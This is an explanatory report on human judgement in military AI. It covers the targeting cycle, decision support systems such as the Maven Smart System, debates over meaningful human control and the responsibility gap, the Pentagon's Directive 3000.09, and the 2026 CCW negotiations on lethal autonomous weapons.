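# Human Judgement in Military AI: Meaningful Human Control, the Human-Machine Interface and AI Literacy

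## How armed forces decide to strike, and where AI enters

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search drone and satellite pictures for possible targets, rank the results, suggest a weapon, and steer some weapons during the last part of their flight. Almost every government that does this says humans remain in charge, but soldiers, lawyers, engineers and diplomats disagree about what that requires. Their disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of how a strike comes about, because a strike rarely results from one decision by one person.

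Militaries decide what to strike through a process called the targeting cycle. It begins with a commander's aims, continues through finding and checking targets, striking them and assessing the results, and then repeats. The American manual on the subject, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), divides the cycle into six phases. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cites an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of the targeting work.

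### One target, from detection to assessment

Suppose a country is fighting along its border, and the enemy keeps hitting one of the country's supply depots with rockets. The enemy fires them from trucks, which then drive away and hide. One of these trucks is parked in a barn at the edge of a village.

The first phase sets the aims. Political leaders decide whether the armed forces may strike across the border and what they must leave alone, and these limits reach the units as rules of engagement. The commander turns these decisions into an objective, which here is to stop the rockets. The armed forces do not know about the barn yet. AI has little visible role at this level. Nadibaidze and colleagues list simulations and early warning among its uses but found few public details.

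The next step is target development. A drone films the village. Image-recognition software, trained on example pictures of launchers, draws a box round a shape in the barn doorway. Other software puts the drone picture on one map with a radar track of last night's rockets and an intercepted radio call, a process called data fusion. An analyst decides whether the box is right, and writes up what the object is, what it does for the enemy and who lives around it. If the software itself proposes the barn as a target and gives it a place in the queue, that is called target nomination. Some systems also use a person's contacts to predict whether that person belongs to an armed group. This is less reliable than recognising a truck. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warns that predictions about human behaviour lack both accurate models and directly observed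 data.

In the third phase, planners match a weapon to the target. A small guided missile would wreck the truck, but a heavy bomb would also destroy the farmhouse next door. Software can list the aircraft and artillery within reach and rank them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study of military planning, think software can gather the facts for this step but cannot replace the planner's judgement, partly because the right weapon depends on what the commander wants, such as whether to put a building out of use for a week or destroy it.

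The commander then decides. A legal adviser gives an opinion but does not make the decision. If the target is sensitive enough, the decision goes to a higher level, sometimes to a minister or head of government. The commander works from a summary, which a language model may have drafted. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) mentions briefings and draft reports among the uses that suppliers advertise.

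The lawyer's questions come from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The duty of distinction permits attacks only on fighters and military objects, so someone must be satisfied that the object in the barn is a launcher and not a grain trailer. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to do everything feasible to check the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the facts turn out to be different. Software can estimate how many people a blast will reach, but the law requires the people who plan or decide the attack to judge whether that number is excessive for one rocket truck.

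In the fifth phase, a crew plans the mission and carries it out. The operator checks the target one last time and can call off the strike if a family has walked into the yard. The weapon may also have onboard AI that recognises the truck and steers the weapon towards it in the final seconds, which is useful when the link to the operator has been lost.

In assessment, the last step of the cycle, analysts study new pictures of the barn, perhaps with software that compares before and after, and report whether the launcher is destroyed and who else was hurt. This is often the first chance to compare the label on the screen with what was in the barn. If nobody looks closely, a wrong label can be counted as a success and carried into the next cycle.

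Militaries call this orderly process deliberate targeting, and it is slow. The American cycle for planning air strikes takes 72 hours, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, so three or four days pass between a headquarters' guidance and the strike. They describe staffs who keep target lists by hand in Excel and PowerPoint, in copies that stop matching, and the resulting errors can kill civilians or friendly troops. A truck that hides somewhere for an hour will be gone long before a strike planned this way. For such targets, militaries use dynamic targeting, which compresses the work into a few quick steps (find, fix, track, target, engage), but air forces reserve only a small number of aircraft for it. Much of AI's appeal is that it might make deliberate targeting as fast as dynamic targeting. Having little time and few people to check each target could then become normal.

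### Advice and autonomy

All the AI used in the barn story before the missile leaves the aircraft is decision support. A decision support system is software that analyses data and suggests targets or courses of action, which a human may accept or reject. An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have discussed autonomous weapons for years in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that this attention has overshadowed decision support systems, which may matter more.

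Weapons that fire by themselves predate the current interest in AI. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which the US military fielded in the 1980s, could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically if their operators switched them to that mode. The same weapon can also be autonomous in one use and not in another. A missile that homes in on a truck its crew picked out does not select its target, but the same missile is an autonomous weapon if the crew sends it over a valley to hit any launcher it recognises. Wood and colleagues want people to stop arguing about "AI" in general, partly because an objection to one kind of system often does not apply to another.

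The law also treats autonomous weapons and software that only advises differently. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would forbid its use. (The United States never ratified the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.) This duty clearly covers autonomous weapons. It is debatable whether software that only advises counts as a means or method of warfare.

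A human "in the loop" must approve each attack, while a human "on the loop" watches and can stop it. Decision support usually keeps someone in the loop, which makes it sound safe. The commander in the barn story has full formal authority to refuse, but nearly everything a refusal could be based on came through the software: which barn got a box, how it was labelled, which radio call appeared beside it on the map, and which weapon was at the top of the list. The commander was never shown the barns without a box. Commanders have always relied on staff work they could not redo themselves, but they could ask an analyst why, and they learned over time which analysts to doubt. Nadibaidze and colleagues conclude that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement, and they report a widespread worry that people become "rubber stamps" when events move fast.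 They use the term "decision support" because it is common, but they do not assume that the software always supports decisions.

Psychologists describe two errors in how people rely on automated systems. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system more than its accuracy warrants, as when an officer approves the barn as a target because the system has drawn a box around it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. The goal is calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches the system's accuracy in the case at hand. The officer would then rely on it more for trucks in open fields and check harder for shapes in dark doorways. Two often proposed remedies are the human-machine interface, meaning the screens, controls, alerts and procedures through which a person understands and directs a system, and AI literacy,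 meaning the knowledge and practice needed to judge when one can rely on an AI system's output.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented decision support system is the Maven Smart System, a software platform that grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven. The Pentagon launched the project in 2017 because its drones filmed far more footage than its analysts could watch. By 2019, the footage from the Middle East alone came to more than 4 million hours. Google worked on the project until its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main industrial partner.

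CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a think-tank guide, describes the system's shared map, which drew on 179 data streams in the version that US Central Command ran in 2024. Yellow boxes mark objects that image recognition has picked out. On the same screen, a user can check a label, select the target, compare the available aircraft or batteries by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) recounts a public demonstration in March 2026 by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. Registering a detection took a "left click, right click, left click", after which it moved into a workflow that ended with a strike. Staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

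Language models were added more recently. They answer questions about uploaded documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help to draft courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was the first model to do this work in Maven, before the company and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over contract terms, including Anthropic's restriction on fully autonomous lethal weapons. One unnamed official said language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS maintains that the extra speed has not reduced rigour or the quality of judgement, but it supports this with figures on speed and headcount and gives no error rates.

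*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studies how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. It reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and had a reputation as the most efficient in American history. Later accounts date this result differently, with Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco placing it in 2022 and CSIS in the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

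The number compares an exercise with a war, and no civilians live near practice targets. Probasco left out operational details because the system was in use, so outsiders cannot tell what "matching the performance" counted, though the general in charge judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. The comparison is good evidence that software can take over a huge amount of fetching and copying, but it doesn't show how often the 20 people were right or how carefully they checked each target. Army leaders hoped to reach a thousand decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. If a cell of 20 people split those decisions among themselves and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each one.

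Maven has since spread quickly. It had about 20,000 users in the spring of 2025. According to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), a senior Pentagon official put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, with the war against Iran driving demand. Every American combatant command, a headquarters that runs operations for a region or function, has licences. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) describes an order that opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the Marine Corps from October 1. Not all of these users choose targets, since the platform also holds troop records and supply data. The ceiling on Palantir's contract rose from $480 million in 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. Allies are also buying the system, and Poland signed a contract for it in November 2026,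 according to *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026).

In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. A program of record is formally approved and has a stable place in the budget. In his memo, Feinberg promised "clear lines of accountability". *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that eight months later Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was directing the programme. Maven now sits under the Super Intelligence Office, formerly the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

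### Four positions

Supporters of meaningful human control want the law to require that the people behind an attack understand it well enough, and have enough time and power over it, for the decision to be theirs. The US government asks for "appropriate levels of human judgement", which lets how much humans are involved, and at what stage, vary with the weapon and the mission, and leaves much to commanders. Sceptics reply that a human's approval often gives them no control over the attack, whichever standard it meets. Advocates of AI literacy focus on whether the people who operate, command and supervise these systems can tell a sound output from a bad one.

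## The case for meaningful human control as a legal requirement

Supporters of meaningful human control begin with two situations that they expect nearly everyone to reject. In one, a machine uses force without any human control. In the other, a person presses a fire button in response to a computer's signal, with no real idea of what will happen. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes described both in a 2016 briefing paper for the Geneva talks. The word "meaningful" is meant to rule out the second situation, which would satisfy a law that only required a human to approve each attack.

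Supporters want a legal requirement because the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution bind people. If the people behind an attack cannot foresee what their weapon will hit, nobody has made the judgements that the law requires, however well the weapon performs. Panama's delegate said at the talks in September 2026 that these principles "require a great deal of human control and reasoning", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript. Austria's delegate worried that without common rules, countries would end up with "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

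### The term and its conditions

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British advocacy group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews. In 2013 the group published a paper on British policy towards unmanned and autonomous weapons. Masoud Zamani, in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), points out that the paper used the phrase in two ways. The group asked the government to commit to meaningful human control "over individual attacks" and to promise not to develop systems that could attack without it. The phrase was therefore both a standard for every attack and a way to define the weapons to ban. Diplomats were using the phrase by the CCW meeting of May 2014.

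The words "individual attacks" matter because the scope of an attack determines how much one approval covers. If an attack could last a month and cover a province, one approval at the start would count as control over everything that followed.

Suppose a commander wants to keep tanks from reaching a bridge and sends a loitering munition over the road that leads there. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. This one attacks anything that fits its target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that sets off an attack, and no human approves the dive. (Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) proposes to build the definition of these weapons, and the rules for them, around such profiles.) Roff and Moyes set four conditions for meaningful control, and the commander would have to meet all of them:

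- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. The commander knows that the munition attacks tanks and leaves tractors alone, in this weather and on this kind of road.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context. That includes who drives along the road at this hour.
- Humans judge and act in time, and can step in. The commander decides while the picture of the road is still true, and someone can call the munition off.
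- Someone is accountable to a certain standard, and knows it beforehand.

Roff and Moyes describe this control as operating before a war, during the fighting and in the investigations afterwards. A commander in the field cannot make up for tests that nobody ran before the army bought the munition.

### Tracking and tracing

In a 2018 paper, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked what counts as control. They drew on the free will debate, in which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people control an action when the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this idea to whole systems of people and machines and arrived at two conditions for control.

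They call one condition tracking, which means that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts around it that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander has reason to hit tanks and to spare ambulances, and the enemy is using an old tracked carrier, marked with a red cross, as an ambulance. If the munition's target profile amounts to "tracked vehicle, hot engine", it will dive on the carrier with or without the cross. The commander's reason to spare ambulances should change the munition's behaviour but doesn't, so tracking fails.

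The other condition is tracing. It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who designed or used it. That person must be able to understand its capabilities and likely effects, and must also understand that others may rightly blame them for the result. Suppose the manufacturer's engineers know that the profile confuses carriers with tanks, but don't know where the army will use the munition. The commander knows the road and its ambulances, but has only seen a hit rate from desert trials. Tracing fails too, because none of the people involved, however competent, can understand what this munition will do on this road.

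Neither test requires a button or a veto, so a weapon with no one watching it could in principle pass both. A drone crew that fires whenever the screen prompts it to could fail them. The account is therefore a better guide to design than counting the humans involved, but it is harder to use as law because someone has to decide which reasons are relevant. If any reason counted, a munition that perfectly tracked a commander's wish to terrorise a village could pass the tracking test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this result by requiring moral reasons, but armies and their lawyers would still have to agree on which moral reasons apply to a given attack.

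### How much control, and for which weapons

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, divided human control of weapons into five levels.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human studies the target and decides before any attack begins | The ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a human chooses among them | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
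| 3 | Software selects a target and a human must approve it | Unacceptable, because of automation bias |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a human has a short time to veto it | Unacceptable, because the time leaves no room for doubt |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no human involved | Unacceptable |

At the top level, Sharkey expects the human to be fully aware of the target area at the time of the attack, to think actively about whether the target is worth attacking and who else might be hurt, and to have a quick way to abort. Sharkey rejects level 3, which is what most people mean by a human in the loop, because a person who sees one proposed target tends to look for reasons to agree. If training or a better screen could cure that tendency, Sharkey's objection would be much weaker.

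The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini think the required level of human control should depend on the mission, where it happens and how the weapon behaves, rather than be the same for every weapon. In their view, the human is there to catch a malfunction before it kills civilians, to be someone investigators can hold responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. They would set the levels through "if-then" rules, with the strictest levels applying by default and exceptions where states agree on them. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles could then operate with only a human veto, because it fires at objects and a slower process would get the crew killed. The loitering munition over a farm road would not qualify for this exception.

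Amoroso and Tamburrini's approach puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less human involvement. The United States' directive on autonomous weapons also lets the level of involvement vary, but it leaves the choice to the armed forces. Amoroso and Tamburrini's approach would make diplomacy harder, because states would have to agree on the exceptions one by one.

### The Red Cross proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the law of war, has relied less on levels of control than on limits that a commander can check before launch. Since 2021 it has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of their use. It would allow them only where no civilians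 are present, and would require a human to supervise them and be able to switch them off.

The limits on time and area replace much of the monitoring that a human would otherwise have to do. A commander can roughly predict what will travel along two kilometres of road in the next twenty minutes, but nobody can do that for a whole district over two days.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, which can change. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily, then returns to its usual route before the weapon strikes. The restriction would have a real military disadvantage. Many fighters travel in pickup trucks, and autonomous weapons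 could not attack such a truck under the ICRC's rule, even if the truck had a mortar bolted to the back.

The working paper gives three reasons for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a serious risk of unlawful harm to civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers. Police and security forces might use it outside war, where human rights law permits force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might get hold of it. The draft text that went into the final negotiations in August contained no such ban, and the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) argued for one again on December 3.

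### Dignity

Many supporters of that ban would apply it even to a machine that never hit the wrong person. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that a machine that kills people treats them as objects, reducing each victim to a set of data points that matched a pattern. When a human decides, there is at least a chance, perhaps a very small one, that they will consider the person's life and hold fire.

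Artillery has always killed soldiers at the hands of strangers. A gunner twenty kilometres away doesn't consider the life of anyone in the trench, and killing someone with a shell is no more respectful than killing them with a drone. Heyns's supporters can answer that an officer decided to shell that trench at that hour, but the commander in the road example also decided to send the munition to that road. The two decisions differ in how specific they are, and a long-range barrage can be less specific than a short flight over two kilometres of road.

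The dignity argument is hardest to defend when a machine makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Someone who holds the argument strictly would have to reject the machine and accept more civilian deaths. Some people are prepared to do so, much as they would reject torture even if it worked. Amanda Sharkey, an AI ethicist who shares the concern about dignity, has advised campaigners not to rely on it alone.

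Dignity also fails to explain why the ICRC's rules would let an autonomous weapon destroy a tank with four people inside but not attack one infantryman beside it. The legal argument explains the difference better, because a person on foot is much easier than a tank to mistake for someone the law protects. The dignity argument also applies to decision support. If it is wrong to kill people because their data fit a pattern, an officer who approves a name from a software list without looking further does something very similar.

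### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. A machine that learns may do things that neither its maker nor its user could foresee, so it seems unfair to blame either. Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in 2007. If an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, the programmers can say that they warned of its limits, and the commander can say that nobody could have predicted this. Punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, likewise says that responsibility "can only be possible if there is meaningful human control".

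In the ambulance example, a commander who knew that the munition confused carriers with tanks was reckless to send it, and military courts can deal with recklessness. If the manufacturer hid the test results, investigators can pursue the manufacturer. The gap is therefore limited to the case in which everyone took proper care and the munition still struck the ambulance. Nobody is guilty in that case, just as nobody is guilty when a steering fin breaks on an ordinary missile. The state still has to answer under international law for unlawful acts by its forces.

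So the gap is narrower than Sparrow suggested, but it remains. When a human gunner mistakes an ambulance for a tank, a court can ask whether a reasonable gunner would have made the same mistake. With the munition, no one was looking at that moment, so the court has to examine the decision to launch, or the tests before it. The evidence will be scattered among a contractor, a procurement office and a headquarters. Tracing helps because it requires someone to bring together what these groups know before the launch. A rule that only required someone's name on a form would not help, and could leave an operator blamed for a failure they had no power to prevent.

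### Too vague, or impossible?

Some critics say the term could mean almost anything, and others say it demands the impossible. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article that asks whether certification would be a better standard than control, makes the first criticism. It argues that meaningful human control might only mean that a human launches the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away. This example is weaker than it looks, because someone that far away with a live picture may know more about the target than a gunner over the next hill, and none of Roff and Moyes's conditions mentions distance.

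Zamani makes a deeper criticism in the Lieber Institute article. By 2024 governments had told the UN secretary-general what they thought meaningful human control required. Humans should have enough information about the weapon and the situation, and exercise judgement "to the extent required" by the law of war. They should also be able to limit the system's tasks, targets, duration, area and scale, change its mission, and interrupt it or switch it off. Zamani objects that "to the extent required" doesn't resolve the dispute, since governments disagree about exactly that extent. The list also mixes legal duties with technical features that suit only some weapons. Nobody can recall certain munitions after launch, yet it is fairly easy to say who is responsible for them, because a human launched them. Software that takes over a planning staff's work might have an off switch and still leave humans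 with less say. Zamani thinks the term works better as a framework for reviewing and designing weapons than as a test on the battlefield.

Supporters can reply that the law of war already relies on words like "excessive" and "feasible", and armies have built manuals and training on them. Officials have also begun to apply the phrase "meaningful human control". According to Gerald Mako in the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), the European Defence Fund makes such control over lethal decisions a binding condition for funding. But "excessive" has been applied for decades, and governments that endorse human control disagree about what it covers. Mako reports that Germany wants to ban weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and adopt binding rules to keep all others under human control. France backs the same structure but is more relaxed about when and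 how much humans must be involved. Britain prefers "context-appropriate" involvement, which Mako places closer to the American view than to the German one.

In Geneva, Singapore's delegate objected to a proposal that humans should stay able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". The delegate said that this amounted to constant control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and cannot work in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. The objection seems right, and it counts against the proposal's wording. Constant remote control also depends on radio links, which can fail. Zamani mentions the Uran-9, a Russian ground robot whose remote control often broke down in Syria.

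According to the United Nations transcript, the Red Cross delegate replied at the same meeting that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A captain who turns on automatic missile defence far out at sea, in a sector with no civilian aircraft, has controlled its effects even if the next ten seconds pass too quickly for anyone to intervene.

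This reply makes the standard possible to meet by letting humans exercise control through settings they chose beforehand. It also makes the standard less distinctive, bringing it close to the American idea that the right kind of human judgement varies with the weapon and the mission. The remaining dispute is over whether the law should ban some weapons outright and whether the limits on the rest are binding.

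### The text of September 2026

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts considered both questions in its last week of work under a three-year mandate. The group decides by consensus, so any state can block a text. Its talks ran into the early hours of September 5, but it formally adopted its report on September 4 because delegates had agreed to stop the clock.

Paragraph 25 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes loss of life, without intervention by a human operating it. According to a further United Nations transcript, the chair explained before the adoption that the definition depends on a system's capability, whatever its designers intended. The chair also addressed a possible loophole by explaining that a weapon still meets the definition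 if humans give it a class of targets, such as tanks, and it selects the individual tank. The case is different if the people planning the attack have themselves identified a particular formation.

The group's December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated combination", while the final version refers to components "operating together". Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), thinks this change could matter a lot. The old wording excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. In a modern network, the sensor that finds a target and the software that checks it may change from one attack to the next, and on a literal reading of the new wording, any of them might count as part of a weapon and need a legal review. Software that only recommends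 targets does not meet the definition by itself, but Sari's reading suggests that it might count as part of an autonomous weapon once it feeds data to one.

The next clauses contain prohibitions. In the draft the ICRC commented on in August, one clause banned using systems whose effects humans cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The final report still restricts systems that cannot comply with the law of war, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

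Paragraph 36 contains the requirement for human control, and delegates disagreed over its word order. Earlier drafts had "human judgement and control", but the final text has "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Israel had objected that the earlier phrase suggested ongoing human control over the system. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force uses, and that the judgement is what has to stay human. Greece and Panama preferred the original but accepted the change.

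Delegates also disagreed about the measures that put control into practice, such as limits on types of target, area and duration. The ICRC called them a minimum for every autonomous weapon and noted that they set no maximum area or time. Bangladesh complained that phrases like "can limit" and "taking into account" would make safeguards optional. Canada did not regard the measures as existing obligations or as obligations that must all be met together.

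The clauses on a weapon's life cycle were cut the most. The August draft required systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version contains none of these words and also drops references to design and development and to ethical considerations. The organisation names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on such changes. The chair's summary includes a weaker requirement, that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of a system in different circumstances. This keeps part of Roff and Moyes's condition on information for the user but loses most of their demand for predictable technology.

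The report ends with measures on responsibility and accountability, and with recommendations that leave its legal status open. Turkey put on record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. It added that paragraph 36 does not rule out autonomous functions within limits a human authorised in advance. Other governments can contest that reading, but it shows how little a state had to concede to join the consensus.

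### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from November 16. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the report to become the basis of a treaty. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes their October proposal, which gave negotiators twenty-five days in 2027 to draft a protocol, the CCW's name for a binding agreement on one type of weapon.

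The size of their support depends on the question. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations in September, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Løvold cites 130 countries that have signalled support for a new treaty in general. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, makes the weaker claim that the same 98 states are "supporting or open to" negotiating one.

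The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia held that existing law is enough and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. It also blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that by Thursday evening every operative part of the treaty proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".

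On Friday and through the night, the treaty's supporters made one concession after another. The proposed "framework protocol" became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, and then just an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the proposal on screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly refused both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

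The change of verb was important because a mandate to negotiate commits states to bargain over an agreement they mean to conclude, whereas elaborating an instrument can mean continuing to draft it. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to elaborate the instrument by consensus, and states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called its outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

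Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Governments have done this before, negotiating the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, where no single country could block them. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

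## The case for leaving the form of human judgement to commanders

American diplomats refuse to include the words "human control" in an agreement on autonomous weapons, but they insist that humans remain responsible for every use of force. At the Geneva session of March 2026, they proposed the phrase "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani.

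The American argument starts from the fact that no treaty prescribes how commanders must meet the law of war's duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution, so they may use binoculars, a staff of forty or a computer. On this view, the people who design, approve, command and operate a weapon are always responsible for what it does, but how they divide the judgement among themselves should depend on the weapon and the mission. Mako and Al-Thani give the example of a counter-drone system under heavy attack, which may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition over a city.

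Courts judge a commander's "good faith" by what the commander honestly and reasonably believed at the time. In 1948 a tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, laying waste to northern Norway, because he had expected a Soviet advance, though it never came. The standard is fair to someone who has to decide quickly with poor information. It is less reassuring when few people understand the weapon, because a commander who knows almost nothing about it can honestly expect it to work. The American position therefore depends on what the armed forces do beforehand to make such expectations well founded.

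### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's rules for that work are in Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter issued it as deputy defense secretary in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks signed a revision in the same post in January 2023. Both versions require designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The wording of this requirement changed from "shall be designed" in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) to "will be designed" in its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the change and objected that the directive never defines which level is appropriate or who decides.

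The sentence requires weapons to be designed to allow judgement, and a separate clause obliges the people who authorise or operate them to act with appropriate care and within the law of war. Neither requires a human to approve each attack. Michael Horowitz, who led the revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The directive controls weapons mainly by requiring approvals, and whether a weapon needs them depends on who selects the target. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. "Any tank of this model" is not a specific group, so a weapon that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous. (The chair of the Geneva talks made nearly the same distinction in September 2026.)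 Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies.

| Weapon and use | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a truck its crew selected | No, it is semi-autonomous |
| A gun that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles while an operator watches and can stop it | No, local defence is exempt |
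| A similar gun, also supervised, that defends an uncrewed vessel on operations | No |
| An automatic jammer that disables equipment without physical or lethal force | No |
| A loitering munition that attacks any tank it finds along a road | Yes, twice |
| An approved autonomous weapon that engineers adapt to a substantially different kind of target | Yes, twice more |

The exemptions for defence cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people, though an aircraft with a crew is equipment too.

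Before development, reviewers check that the design allows for human judgement in the way planners expect to use the weapon, and that it accounts for risks to anything other than the target. If the weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Before fielding, reviewers require demonstrations that trained operators understand the system and its controls, that it has been tested in realistic conditions against an enemy who takes countermeasures, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole procedure in cases of urgent military need.

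Commanders have less freedom under these rules than the word "appropriate" suggests. A ship's defensive gun does not need senior approval in its original role, but a commander who wanted to let it search for targets ashore would need that approval.

The rules do have gaps. They cover only weapons, so they exclude Maven and similar software, however much that software shapes the choice of targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating such targeting software as a weapon system. The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous also depends partly on what crews do. A missile that finds its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that make the seeker likely to detect only the chosen target when it switches on. With looser procedures, the same missile would be autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an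 Overhaul*, observes that doctrine and policy alone make some weapons semi-autonomous. Outsiders also cannot check how the reviews work in practice. The Pentagon would not say whether it had reviewed any autonomous weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### The directive in 2026

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the 2023 text as the latest version. On June 5 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to its policy.

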